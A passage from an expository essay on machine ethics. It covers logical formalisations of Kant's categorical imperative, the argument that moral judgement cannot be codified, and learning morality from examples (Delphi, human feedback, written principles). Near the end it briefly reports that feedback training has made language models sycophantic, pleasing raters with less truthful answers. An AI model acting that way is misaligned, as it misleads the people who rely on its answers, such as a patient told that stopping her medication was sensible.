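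The fault looks easy to repair. The condition could require only that the circumstances hold without the goal in some world, and that they hold without the act in some world. The argument about lying above still works after that change, but somebody would have to recheck that the axiom is consistent and rerun the tests.

Singh ran eight tests on the system and on two rivals: the plain logic of obligation with no Kantian axiom, and the philosopher Moshe Kroy's 1976 attempt to formalise Kant's test. The tests check, among other things, whether an obligation on one person applies to everyone, whether obligations can contradict each other, and whether the system can prohibit both conventional and natural acts. Singh's system passed all eight, Kroy's passed two, and the plain logic passed none. But Singh chose the tests and used them while developing the system, so its perfect score is not surprising.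 None of the tests checks that the system permits a harmless act, a check that would have exposed the fault.

### Olson's derivation of the false promise

Olson's logic leaves circumstances out of the maxim, because an agent could keep adding circumstances until the maxim passed. A maxim has just an act and a purpose. In the main example, Karli will make a false promise to repay her friend Jan in order to get money for travelling:

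$$\text{For}\big(\text{Does}(karli, \text{falsePromise}(jan)),\ \text{HasTravelMoney}(karli)\big)$$

To universalise a maxim, the program replaces the names in it with variables. The agent, and anyone or anything that the purpose mentions, becomes "every". Whatever appears only in the act becomes "some". Karli's maxim therefore turns into "everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone":

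$$\forall a_1\,\big(\text{Wills}(a_1, \text{HasTravelMoney}(a_1)) \rightarrow \exists a_2\ \text{Does}(a_1, \text{falsePromise}(a_2))\big)$$

This step matters because a law that everyone make false promises to Jan would be a different and very strange law.

The logic also has rules about rational willing. Someone who wills a thing does not will its opposite, and she wills whatever follows from what she wills. If she acts for a purpose, she takes her act to be a cause of that purpose. Olson then supplies three background facts:

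- **Fact 1.** Someone other than Karli wants travel money.
- **Fact 2.** Promising to repay gets a person the money only if the other person believes the promise.
- **Fact 3.** People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones.

The proof runs as follows.

1. Karli wills that everyone who wants travel money make a false promise.
2. Someone else wants travel money (fact 1), so she wills a world that contains at least one false promise.
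3. In that world, nobody believes promises to repay (fact 3).
4. Promising to repay therefore does not get anyone the money (fact 2).
5. A false promise is a kind of promise, so Karli wills that her own false promise not get her the money.
6. But Karli also wills her maxim, so she wills that her false promise get her the money.
7. She cannot rationally will both, so acting on the maxim is impermissible.

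The proof is valid, but fact 3 is far too strong. If one false promise anywhere destroys all trust, then Karli's promise to Jan is enough to destroy it. The contradiction follows from her maxim alone, so steps 1 and 2, which make the argument Kantian, are unnecessary. Olson accepts that promising survives occasional breaches and plans to add terms such as "most" and "few" to the logic. Fact 3 could then become "people do not believe promises to repay if most of them are false". Karli's single lie would no longer be enough to produce the contradiction, so the proof would need the universal law again. But somebody would have to find out how many false promises it takes before people stop lending.

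The murder proof depends on the universal law. Karli plans to murder the other candidate for a job so that she will be hired and keep the job securely. Olson supplies the facts that this plan works only if nobody murders Karli, and that somebody else wants to be hired over her. If everyone murders their rivals for a job, somebody murders Karli, and her plan fails. A surgeon may make the same movement with a knife as a murderer, but the maxim of cutting into a willing patient to save her life passes, because surgery would still save lives if every surgeon acted on it.

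In the last proof, Karli resolves never to help anyone so that she has time for leisure. Everyone wants leisure, so under the universal law nobody helps anybody. Olson adds that no one can stay alive without some help from others, for example as an infant. Karli therefore wills a world in which she is not alive, which is a contradiction because she has to be alive to will anything. Olson sorts duties by the kind of contradiction. A duty is perfect if the act would no longer achieve its purpose under the universal law, and imperfect if the agent would lose something she needs in order to will anything. Karli's duty is imperfect, so she must help some people at some times.

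The formal result is a little odd because maxims keep their purposes. Olson derives that Karli must help someone *for the purpose of having leisure time*, which is not why Kant thought we should help people. The murder proof also depends on the purpose. If Karli kills Jan simply because she wants Jan dead, the killing achieves its purpose however many other people kill. The rule about being alive could still forbid the killing, but only if the program also includes the fact that somebody wants Karli dead.

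Olson's test permits a maxim exactly when no contradiction follows from it. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every set of statements in a logic with "all" and "some", whether a contradiction follows. A machine that has found no contradiction may not have searched for long enough. Olson treats a maxim as impermissible by default until the machine shows it is permissible. This is cautious but could stop a robot from doing something harmless. A designer could avoid the problem by limiting the test to a fixed number of people and acts, so that the search always ends.

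### The humanity formula as a causal model

Kant's second formula forbids treating anyone merely as a means, and applying it does not require the machine to imagine everyone acting the same way. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, turn the formula into a check on a causal model. The model lists the possible acts, their consequences, the equations that connect them, the goal of each act, and whether each event helps or harms each person.

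An act treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals benefits them and none harms them. Lindner and Bentzen give two definitions of treating someone as a means. The narrower one requires the act to bring about something that both affects the person and helps cause the goal. The wider one requires only that at least one direct consequence of the act affects the person. An act is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end.

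In their version of the false promise, Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice with the goal of keeping the money for ever. Borrowing affects Alice, and Bob's goal harms her, so the act is impermissible. The program reaches this verdict without assuming anything about what would happen to trust if everyone did the same. In another case, Bob gives Alice flowers only because Celia will be happy to see Alice pleased. Everyone benefits, but the act is impermissible because Alice's happiness is not one of Bob's goals. It becomes permissible if her happiness is also one of his goals.

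This is stricter than Kant's own formula. Lindner and Bentzen accept that a taxi passenger would need to have the driver's earnings among their goals. A person who fights off a murderer would even need to have the goal of keeping the murderer out of jail. Kant's formula requires less of the taxi passenger because the driver has agreed to the journey, but the model doesn't represent consent.

Their two definitions can also lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose somebody diverts a runaway tram from five people towards one. On the narrower definition, the one person is not a means, because their death does not help to save the five, so diverting the tram is permissible. On the wider definition, the person is a means and not an end, so diverting the tram is impermissible. Lindner and Bentzen leave the choice of definition to whoever builds the model.

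Duties to help need an extra principle. If Bob lets Alice drown, he is not using her for anything, so both rescuing her and walking away are permissible. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add that, among permissible acts, an agent should choose one whose goals benefit the most people. This gives the right answer for Alice's case, but counting the people who benefit is closer to utilitarianism than to the formula. They also admit that the model cannot handle Kant's example of a man who neglects his talents, because he benefits whether he works or enjoys himself. The program is a free Python library, and getting a verdict takes a few lines of code once somebody has written the model.

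### Reasons that everyone could act on

J. N. Hooker and Tae Wan Kim of Carnegie Mellon University start from reasons instead of purposes. (This is not the Hooker who argued for a decision procedure based on rules.) Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, describe every action as following a plan of the form "if these reasons apply, do this", which is already close to a line of code. If I think that certain reasons justify my act, I have to accept that they would justify the same act for anyone. The generalisation principle follows from this. A plan is acceptable only if the agent can rationally believe that its reasons would still hold if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. In symbols, where C stands for the reasons and A for the act:

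$$\Diamond P\Big(C(a) \wedge A(a) \wedge \forall x\,\big(C(x) \Rightarrow A(x)\big)\Big)$$

Here P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ means "agent *a* can rationally believe that".

Suppose I see some watches in an open case and steal one, because I want a watch and can get away with it. Many other customers have the same reasons to steal one. If they all did, the shop would lock the watches under glass and install alarms. I could then no longer get away with it, so my plan fails the test. The plan must also be as general as the agent's real reasons. If an ambulance driver uses the siren to get to a meeting with his boss, and would also use it to collect his children, his plan is to use it whenever it is important to be on time.

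Hooker and Kim add two more principles, one against interfering with other people's plans and one for choosing the most useful act among those that pass the other tests. They think this protects people better than giving autonomy a score, as the Andersons' later programs do. For example, a company might lie in court to send an innocent manager to prison because this would please ten thousand shareholders. If each shareholder's benefit counts as 1, violating the manager's autonomy must count as −10,001 to rule out the lie. With only one shareholder, −2 would be enough. Hooker and Kim see no reason why the value of the manager's autonomy should depend on how many people would gain from violating it.

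Hooker and Kim also discuss a case close to the home-care one, in which a patient refuses medication and the machine must decide whether to notify an overseer. The Andersons hold that it should not, because notifying would violate her autonomy. Hooker and Kim disagree. The patient may prefer that the overseer not know, but telling him does not stop her from doing anything she plans to do. Notifying would violate her autonomy if it made her lose privileges she planned to use, unless she had given informed consent when she entered the institution. The argument is easy to check, but it relies on a narrow idea of autonomy. Many patients would think a machine wronged them by revealing their secrets, even if this did not interfere with anything they planned to do.

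### The home-care case

Before the universal law test can begin, someone has to state the assistant's maxim. Suppose it is "When my patient has stopped taking a heart drug and asks me not to tell the relative who manages her care, I will tell that relative so that my patient starts taking it again." We then imagine a world in which every home-care assistant does this and patients know it.

Whether telling still works in that world depends on how the assistants find out. If they rely on what patients tell them, patients who want to keep a secret from their families will stop telling the assistants too. The assistants will then have nothing to pass on, so the maxim fails. If they learn from a pill dispenser that records each dose, they can still tell relatives, so the maxim passes. But patients might start emptying the dispenser into the sink, and then the maxim would fail again.

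The result would most likely be mixed. Suppose 30 in every 100 patients would hide their missed doses, and telling a relative would still help many of the other 70. Neither Singh's logic nor Olson's accounts for these numbers. In Singh's logic, an effective maxim achieves its goal in every world where the agent wills it, while in Olson's an act either causes its purpose or does not. A designer would have to decide how often telling must work before the maxim passes, and the verdict could depend on that decision, just as the utilitarian verdict depended on the value of trust.

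If the maxim passes, telling the son is only permissible. Keeping quiet and urging the patient to see her doctor might be permissible too. To conclude that the assistant *must* tell him, the program would have to show that the maxim of not telling him fails.

### Where the premises come from

A theorem prover can guarantee that a conclusion follows from its premises, but it cannot check whether the premises are true. If somebody gives Olson's program the premise that lenders trust everyone no matter what, its proof against the false promise no longer works. In each of these systems, a person supplied the maxim or the model, the definitions, and the facts about the world.

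Hooker and Kim accept this, and argue that their approach needs human judgement "only in matters of fact". That would be an advantage over a utilitarian program, whose designer has to supply values as well as facts. But the claim is only partly true of the systems in this section. Before the program can reach a verdict, the designer has to decide how many failures make a maxim ineffective and whether the person in front of the diverted tram is a means, and these are not matters of fact.

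The facts the universal law test requires are mostly predictions about how people would react. If all borrowers lied, lenders would stop believing them; if all customers stole, the shop would lock up its watches; and if all assistants told relatives what patients said, patients would stop confiding in them. The test therefore requires predicting what a whole society would do if a practice became universal, though not what one act will do on one occasion.

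Predicting what would happen if everyone acted on a maxim can be easier than predicting the actual effects of one act, because a rough answer is often enough. Nobody has to calculate when lending would collapse to see that it would not survive if every borrower lied. It can also be harder, because nobody can observe the imagined world. A hospital can measure how often urging patients to tell their families works, but it cannot follow patients in a world where every assistant tells the families itself. The best it could do is study clinics that already notify relatives routinely, and estimate how many more patients would keep quiet if every clinic did the same.

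## The argument that both theories need judgement that no rule supplies

Each program described so far left part of the work to a person, such as listing the options or supplying facts about lending. Several philosophers think these steps depend on judgement, the ability to see which features of a particular case matter, and how they matter, when no stated rule settles the question. If they are right, adding more rules to the same kind of program will not remove the need for a person.

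The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Whenever someone applies consequentialism or Kantian ethics to a case, the theory leaves some questions open.
2. Settling those questions takes judgement.
3. Judgement is not codifiable. In other words, nobody can write down a finite set of rules that gives the right verdict in every case without further judgement.
4. A computer can only follow rules.
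5. Therefore, no computer can apply either theory.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, use a shorter version against autonomous weapons. A weapon could make moral judgements only if moral judgement were codifiable, and they hold that it is not. They do not expect better technology to change this. If they are right, they write, their claims hold "in every possible world where there are minds and morality". (They have a separate argument about whether a machine can act for the right reasons.)

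### What the theories leave open

Some act, or several tied acts, must have the best outcome, but a consequentialist agent still has to find one. In the home-care case, the assistant had three options: tell the son, keep quiet, or urge the patient to see her doctor. A good nurse might think of asking the patient whether she would take a call from her pharmacist. That could turn out better than any of the three, but a program that only chooses from a list of options would miss it if it wasn't listed. Act utilitarianism counts every effect on everyone, but it includes no method for deciding which acts or effects to think about first.

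A Kantian has to state a maxim before testing it. A borrower might think of his act only as signing the form that gets him cash. Everyone could sign forms to get cash, so his maxim may well pass. It fails once he describes the act as making a promise he won't keep, but the universal law test gives him no way to notice that he is doing this. The Kant scholar Barbara Herman argued in *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1985) that people learn to notice such features as they grow up, through what she called rules of moral salience, and that they need this training before they can use the test.

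As Purves and colleagues point out, defenders of moral theories largely accept that applying a theory takes judgement. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, wrote that human affairs are too complicated for any rule of conduct to hold without exception. Brad Hooker, who wants rules to dominate everyday decisions, says that deciding whether a rule applies can take "sensitivity, imagination, interpretation, and judgment". Samuel Scheffler, known for his work on consequentialism, says that nobody could use a moral decision procedure without such faculties. Ross thought that when prima facie duties conflict, all we can do is study the situation until we form an opinion about which is weightier.

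Mill concedes less than the argument needs. He was writing about everyday rules such as "do not lie", and he thought people could use the principle of utility to decide between them when they clashed. The other three concede more, since they say people need judgement even to apply the rules or weigh the duties.

O'Neill (1998), in *Universalism and particularism*, reports that some defenders of principles see judgement as the skill of finding an act that satisfies several principles at once. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) describes a machine that could look for such an act by checking whether each action on a list violates any duty. But this again requires a list, and the pharmacist's call, which might both respect the patient's confidence and protect her health, was not on it. O'Neill adds that both sides of the debate about principles have found it hard to explain how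 judgement works.

Here is what somebody applying each theory has to be able to do:

| Skill | Consequentialism | Kantian ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing what matters | Think of the people and effects that could change the total, such as the patient's trust | See which features belong in the maxim, such as her request for secrecy |
| Predicting | Estimate what this act will do on this occasion | Estimate how people would react if everyone acted on the maxim |
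| Describing the act | Divide up the options finely enough to include the best one | State the act, circumstances and purpose on which the agent would really be acting |
| Comparing or reconciling considerations | Put health and trust on one scale | Find an act that fulfils several duties, or decide which duty gives way |
| Recognising an exception | See when a useful rule of thumb would do harm | See when a new fact changes the maxim, so that the old verdict no longer holds |
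| Knowing when to stop or ask | Decide when more calculation would cost more than it is worth | Decide how much help is enough, and when the choice belongs to someone else |

A program can look up some of the table's predictions in hospital records, so those do not take judgement in the sense defined above. But people only collect figures on effects they have thought of, so noticing and describing have to come before measurement. The premise that settling the open questions takes judgement is therefore most plausible for noticing what matters, describing the act and recognising exceptions.

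### Rules for applying rules

In *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant explained why these skills cannot be reduced entirely to rules. He defined judgement as the capacity "to distinguish whether something falls under a given rule", as translated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Aesthetics and Teleology*. If we had a rule for doing this, we would still have to decide whether that rule applied to the case in front of us, which would take judgement again or yet another rule, and so on without end.

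The home-care assistant might start with the rule "Keep the patient's confidences." This doesn't settle whether the assistant should keep the record in her pill dispenser private, since she has never mentioned it. The designer could add that information is confidential if the patient would expect it to stay private, but it is unclear whether she would expect that of a dispenser her son bought and set up. If the designer then added a rule about reasonable expectations, somebody would still have to decide what is reasonable. Each addition settles some cases but introduces a new term that somebody has to apply.

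Kant concluded that judgement is a talent that people can practise but no school can teach. A physician, judge or politician may know many excellent rules, and even teach them well, but still apply them badly, either for lack of talent or for lack of training through examples and real cases. *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) applies the same reasoning to computers. It argues that no rule can contain the criteria for its own application. A designer who cannot foresee every misreading of an instruction might give the machine general moral rules to keep its behaviour within acceptable limits, but those rules need interpreting too.

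The regress proves that something must eventually apply a rule without consulting another one, but not that only a person can do this. An old thermostat turns on the heating when a metal strip bends, without consulting a rule about what counts as cold. Kant thought that mathematics can specify in advance the cases to which its rules apply. A computer's basic instructions are similar, because its circuits respond differently to high and low voltages without any need for interpretation. The difficulty arises with words like "confidence" and "harm", because no circuit responds directly to what they describe.

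### Codes and their exceptions

Kant's regress would arise even for someone with a perfect set of moral rules, but McDowell (1979) argues in *Virtue and Reason* that no one could have such a set. However carefully we wrote the rules, he argues, we would meet cases where applying them mechanically seemed wrong. We need not have changed our minds in these cases, because no formula could have captured our view in the first place.

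Seo and Thorson, in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, give an example from the American playwright Jean Kerr. Before a dinner party, she told her three young sons not to go in the living room, use the guest towels, or leave their bicycles on the front steps. They ate the daisies on the dining table, which she hadn't forbidden. She could have added a rule about daisies, but it wouldn't have covered the other things on the table, which presumably included candles.

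The exceptions to moral rules also have exceptions, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* treats this as a large part of the case against relying on principles. For example, the assistant should keep the patient's secret unless her life is in danger. But if she understands the danger and accepts it, perhaps it should still keep the secret, unless depression is affecting her decision. Wright's answer set programming can represent a chain like this if somebody thinks of each exception in advance.

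McDowell also doubts that a designer could divide good character into separate parts. If kindness were only a sensitivity to other people's feelings, a kind person would give way whenever somebody was going to be upset, even when another person had a right to the thing in dispute. To be kind in the right way, they must also see when a right matters more, which requires the sensitivity we call fairness. An assistant with separate modules for kindness and fairness would still need a way to decide which one to follow.

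In another of McDowell's examples, a person misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. Their concern for their friends and the fact that this friend needs comfort explain the choice. But suppose they had also promised the host that they would come. If people ranked their concerns in a fixed order, the ranking could explain why this person still chose to comfort the friend. McDowell thinks that no ranking made in advance would suit every situation, and that good judgement consists in seeing one fact, here the friend's trouble, as the one to act on.

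McDowell argues that judgement without a formula can be rational, though many readers will suspect it is just a matter of taste. He uses an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil learns to "add 2" and writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, but then continues with 1004, 1008, and insists that he is doing the same thing. His answers up to 1000 fitted both our rule and his. McDowell argues that we agree on how to continue, even in arithmetic, because we share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way. If arithmetic depends on this sense, then a moral judgement that depends on it can be rational too.

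This defends uncodified judgement against the charge of being arbitrary, but it does not prove that morality is uncodifiable. Wittgenstein's example is "add 2", a rule so codifiable that a basic calculator applies it reliably. McDowell's evidence for uncodifiability is that every moral code we know of runs into cases its authors did not expect. That is good evidence about the codes people have written, but weaker support for his claim that such cases would *inevitably* turn up.

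### Reasons that change sides

Particularism is the view that moral thought does not depend on moral principles. Jonathan Dancy, its best-known defender, sets it out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. His main argument is holism about reasons, the claim that a feature which is a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason on the other side. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that swaps how red and blue things look, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Similarly, the fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but for someone protesting against an unjust law it can be a reason to do it.

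Holism would affect the home-care assistant too. The patient's request for secrecy is normally a reason to keep quiet. But if she has suddenly become suspicious of everyone she used to trust, that could be a sign of illness, and the same request would then be a reason to alert someone.

Under an absolute principle, every act of a certain kind is wrong, whatever else is true of it. Under a contributory principle, a certain feature always counts against an act, but other features may outweigh it. Ross's prima facie duties are contributory, which is why they can conflict without contradiction. If Dancy's holism is right, even contributory principles fail, because a feature that counts against one act might count for nothing in another, or count in its favour. A program that gives each duty a fixed weight and adds up the results would then go wrong in fixing the weights, before it added them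 up.

*Principled Ethics* (2006), by Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, opposes Dancy's *Ethics Without Principles*. *a matter of principle* (2007), a review of both books, credits them with bringing the dispute to a head. McKeever and Ridge reply that holism is compatible with principles, because a principle can state the conditions under which a feature counts for or against an act. Act utilitarianism, for example, implies that breaking the law is sometimes good and sometimes bad, and it explains the difference by the effect on well-being. So morality is not uncodifiable just because the same feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another. To show that it is uncodifiable, a particularist would have to argue that nobody could finish listing the conditions.

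Some particularists do claim this. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), Ridge and McKeever describe Richard Holton's view that each moral truth has a principle that explains it, but no finite set of principles explains them all. This is close to what the argument against machines requires. Ridge and McKeever also say that a principle can be a useful guide even if applying it takes judgement and sensitivity. That defends principles but gives little help to a programmer, because a program, unlike a doctor, cannot use such a principle until somebody supplies the judgement.

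### Patterns that nobody can state

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that right acts must have something in common. Children learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples, then apply it to new cases in ways other people can mostly follow. Their minds are finite, so they cannot have memorised a verdict for every possible case. If the acts people call right shared no pattern, nobody could learn the word from examples, and we could not explain why speakers agree as much as they do.

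McDowell accepts that pupils learn from surprisingly little teaching, often a few examples and some talk about why each was the thing to do. But he thinks it would be even more surprising if they worked out a hidden formula from so little. His simpler explanation is that, given a shared human nature and way of life, such teaching changes which situations strike pupils as similar. Dancy compares moral knowledge to knowing how to use the word "and". He doubts that the word has a core meaning shared by "two and two make four", "John and Mary lifted the boulder" and "the smoke rose higher and higher", but competent speakers have no trouble with these uses.

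These replies show that people may learn a pattern without being able to state it, but not that there is no pattern to learn. Most of us can recognise a friend's face in a crowd, but few could write instructions that would let a stranger do it. Dancy's comparison is also awkward for anyone who wants to exclude computers. Today's language models use "and" in all of these ways, though nobody gave them a list. If knowing what cruelty is resembles knowing how to use "and", a machine might learn that as well.

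Most philosophers, including those on both sides of this dispute, accept that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way, a relation known as supervenience. So we can imagine an enormous table that pairs every complete description of a case with a verdict. Ridge and McKeever explain that neither side counts this table as a moral principle, because it is full of irrelevant detail and explains nothing. However, a computer's output can be correct without explaining anything. Nobody could store the table, but a much smaller program might reproduce most of the entries that matter in practice. If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that finite minds have learned a pattern, we have some reason to think such a program could exist.

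### Two kinds of rule

The premise that a computer can only follow rules looks obvious, because a program is a finite list of instructions that the machine carries out one at a time. Purves and colleagues say little in its defence and rely on Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards. Dreyfus attacked the assumption that a system of formal rules could reproduce skilled human behaviour. Somebody betting on horses could write rules about age, weight and past results, but a particular race may depend on the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's quarrel with the owner. People notice such things because they understand racing and life in general, and Dreyfus thought that no list of facts and rules could replace this understanding. More recently, Bellaby argued in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* (2021) that autonomous weapons are not full ethical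 agents because of "the restrictions of their coding".

But the word "rule" changes its meaning between the premises. When McDowell and Dancy deny that rules can capture moral judgement, they mean statements about what to do, such as "keep your promises". When we say that a computer follows rules, we mean the instructions in its program. In an artificial neural network, a kind of program that learns from examples, the basic instruction is to multiply each input *x* by a stored number *w*, add up the results, and apply a simple function *f* to the total:

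$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n)$$

Training changes the numbers stored in a neural network but not the instructions for calculating with them. Those instructions are the same whether the network is sorting secrets from gossip or cats from dogs, so they are not a moral rule. The network carries out the arithmetic exactly, but its programmers need not have put any statement about secrets into it.

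Seo and Thorson distinguish rule-governed behaviour from rule-following behaviour. A falling rock is rule-governed, because physical laws describe its motion and it cannot make a mistake. Somebody working out a tip is following a rule, because they can make a mistake that other people could correct. A computer's circuits and the cells of a human brain are both rule-governed, like the rock. This leaves open whether the computer or the person follows moral rules, or shows good judgement where there are none.

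Seo and Thorson assume that human moral reasoning is a kind of computation. On their account, somebody obeying the rule "When shopping, do not take things without paying" must first recognise that they are in a shop, which takes many smaller computations, most of them outside awareness. Seo and Thorson accept that it is "rules all the way down", but they do not think this stops anyone from acting, because the rules at the bottom are nothing like moral principles and operate without anyone having to interpret them.

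A defender of the argument could use "rule" in the wide sense throughout, so that it covers arithmetic. Computers would then only follow rules. But the claim about judgement would have to become the much stronger claim that no finite set of instructions *of any kind* could give the right verdicts. Kant, McDowell and Dancy offer little support for that, since they are discussing formulas that people might state and apply. It would also be hard to reconcile with people having finite brains, unless brains do something that no computer could simulate.

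McDowell allows that a scientist might find a physiological mechanism that explains why someone reliably continues a series correctly. He adds that this explanation would leave something out, because a person could write the right numbers while feeling that mere habit had taken over. His objection concerns what it is to understand a rule and does not exclude a mechanism that gives the right answers.

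Other arguments against machines do not depend on codifiability. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, note that much concern about moral machines comes from the plausible claim that robots will lack capacities such as empathy. Purves and colleagues consider views on which judgement requires consciousness or practical wisdom. If one of these views is correct and no computer could have the required capacity, then no computer could exercise judgement, but the reason would be the missing capacity rather than the limits of rules.

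### Where hand-written rules run out

The argument does succeed against a narrower target, which is moral rules written out by hand. In an open-ended setting such as a patient's home, no designer can specify every case the rules apply to and every exception. The same is true of a single principle, such as maximising well-being, if the designer also has to write out by hand how to recognise the options and their effects. Philosophers have sometimes made this point too easily. *Virtues and rules* calls attacks on "mechanical" rules one of the best-known rhetorical tropes in contemporary philosophy. Few defenders of moral rules ever claimed that the rules could be applied without a thoughtful person, but people who build machines have proposed something close to that.

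*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion from the engineering side. It claims that nobody can build a satisfactory moral reasoner by applying existing automated reasoning methods to their chosen ethical theory. It treats this as a reason to study the practical problems, not as proof that they can't be solved.

Written rules can still work well where the designer controls the setting. Sparks points out in *Machines and Moral Judgment* that in chess, if the players are trying to win, a good move is simply one that makes winning more likely. Similarly, a pill dispenser that must never release two doses within four hours needs only a clock and a counter to apply its rule. Incomplete rules may also be worth having for their strictness, which, according to Tolmeijer and colleagues, is why the roboticist Ronald Arkin preferred models based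 on principles. The definition of "codifiable" requires the right verdict in every case, a very high standard that Kant's learned physician does not meet, though patients still consult him.

A designer could also keep the principle explicit and train a system to notice and describe the facts it applies to. The assistant might use a network to recognise that the patient has told it something in confidence, then pass that description to a program that runs the universal law test or adds up expected utilities. Tolmeijer and colleagues say that classifiers, programs that learn to sort cases into categories, come closest to implementing particularism. In this design, a classifier would supply part of what both theories presuppose. How reliably the machine applied the theory would then depend on how often the classifier was right, and the argument from codifiability gives no way to estimate that.

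Sparks would deny that such a machine made moral judgements, however accurate it was. Making a moral judgement requires being able to ask whether it really is right to maximise utility or to universalise a maxim, and a machine bound to one theory never asks this. But this ability goes beyond applying the theory, and Sparks sees no reason to think a machine could not have it.

Dreyfus, too, treated neural networks as different from programs built from symbols and rules. In *Making a Mind versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), he and his brother Stuart, an engineer, accepted that a network could learn without anyone first writing a theory of the subject, but they worried about how it would generalise. Any set of examples fits many patterns, just as the pupil's numbers up to 1000 fitted two rules. They thought a network might need something like human needs, emotions and a human body to pick out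 the same similarities that we do.

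## The case for learning moral judgement from examples

Kant and McDowell both thought that judgement cannot be written down as a set of rules, and that people develop it through examples. If a program can also learn from examples and correction, its designer does not have to be able to state what it has learned, and the failure of hand-written rules no longer counts against the program.

A program that learns moral judgement from examples would have to do more than memorise them. A home-care assistant trained on a thousand cases about secrets will still meet a patient whose situation matches none of them, and its answer has to depend on the features that matter in her case. Good evidence that a program can learn this way therefore comes from cases it hasn't seen, and the evidence is stronger when those cases differ more from the training cases.

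### Delphi

In the simplest kind of training, people label short descriptions of acts as good or bad, and a training procedure slightly adjusts the numbers stored in a neural network whenever its output differs from the label. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) used this method to build Delphi, which they describe in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* They took a language model specialised in common-sense questions and trained it on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements about everyday situations.

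Delphi's answers could change when a user changed a single word. It classified "killing a bear" as wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" as OK, and "killing a bear to please a child" as wrong. It classified throwing a metal ball as dangerous and throwing a meatball as rude, though nobody had written a rule about bears or meatballs into the program.

On examples held back from training, Delphi's answers matched the crowd's judgement 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, a leading general-purpose language model of the time. The test examples came from the same collection as the training examples. About one answer in 14 was still wrong by this measure, which is a high error rate for everyday use. At that rate, an assistant that made 50 such judgements a day would get three or four wrong.

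The person typing the question also identifies some of the morally relevant facts. Delphi's answer to "helping a friend spread fake news" was that it's bad, but whoever typed those words had already noticed that the news was fake. A home-care assistant would have to identify such facts itself.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledged that Delphi was inconsistent and had pervasive biases. According to *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, other researchers found that its answers fitted liberal Western views, for example by putting autonomy ahead of community and divinity. A critical reply, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), objects to the data. Delphi's answer to "drinking soy milk if I'm allergic to soy" was that it's bad, which is medical advice, and its answer to "drinking coffee if you're Mormon" was that you shouldn't, which is a religious rule. The reply also questions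 whether anyone could say what a representative sample of moral situations would look like. Without one, the 92.8 per cent figure measures success only on the situations somebody happened to collect.

Jiang and colleagues, who published a journal version of their paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, presented Delphi as a first step towards a system that would use moral theory as well as examples. They took their framework from the American philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed a procedure for finding the patterns in people's considered moral opinions, and in 1971 added constraints from a theory of justice. On this view ethics needs "work from both ends". Common sense sometimes corrects the theory, and the theory sometimes shows that a popular belief is unjust. Delphi covered only the end that starts from people's opinions.

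### Human feedback and written principles

Companies that build today's language models rely less on verdicts about single acts and more on comparisons between whole answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. The usual assumption is that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

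$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

For instance, if A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that raters will choose A about 73 per cent of the time. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers.

Raters don't have to explain their choices, so this method appeals to people who think judgement can't be written down. A nurse comparing two replies to the patient who has stopped taking her heart drug might prefer the one that asks about side effects before mentioning her son, and she can be right without being able to say why. But the reward model learns what raters prefer, and people also prefer to hear that they are right. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* reports that such training has moved models towards human values, but has also led them to produce answers that please the rater but are less truthful,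 a fault known as sycophancy. A sycophantic assistant might tell the patient that stopping the drug was sensible.

Developers also write principles and train models to interpret them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published one such method in 2022. The model drafts an answer, criticises it against a written principle, and rewrites it. The developer then trains the model on the rewritten answers. Later, a model uses the principles to compare pairs of answers, and its choices replace many of the human ratings.

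This resembles a top-down design, since somebody has stated the principles. But the principles can be as vague as "respect the patient's privacy", because the model has learned from an enormous amount of text how people use words like "privacy". A trained network applies the principle, well or badly, without looking up a further rule, so Kant's regress does not start.

Anthropic and OpenAI both combine rules with judgement in their guidance for models. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2026 leaves most decisions to the model's judgement and adds a short list of things it must never do, such as help someone build a weapon capable of mass casualties. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions by who gave them and includes some rules that no user can override and many defaults that users can change. Both companies use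 fixed rules where one mistake could be disastrous or where they want the model to be predictable.

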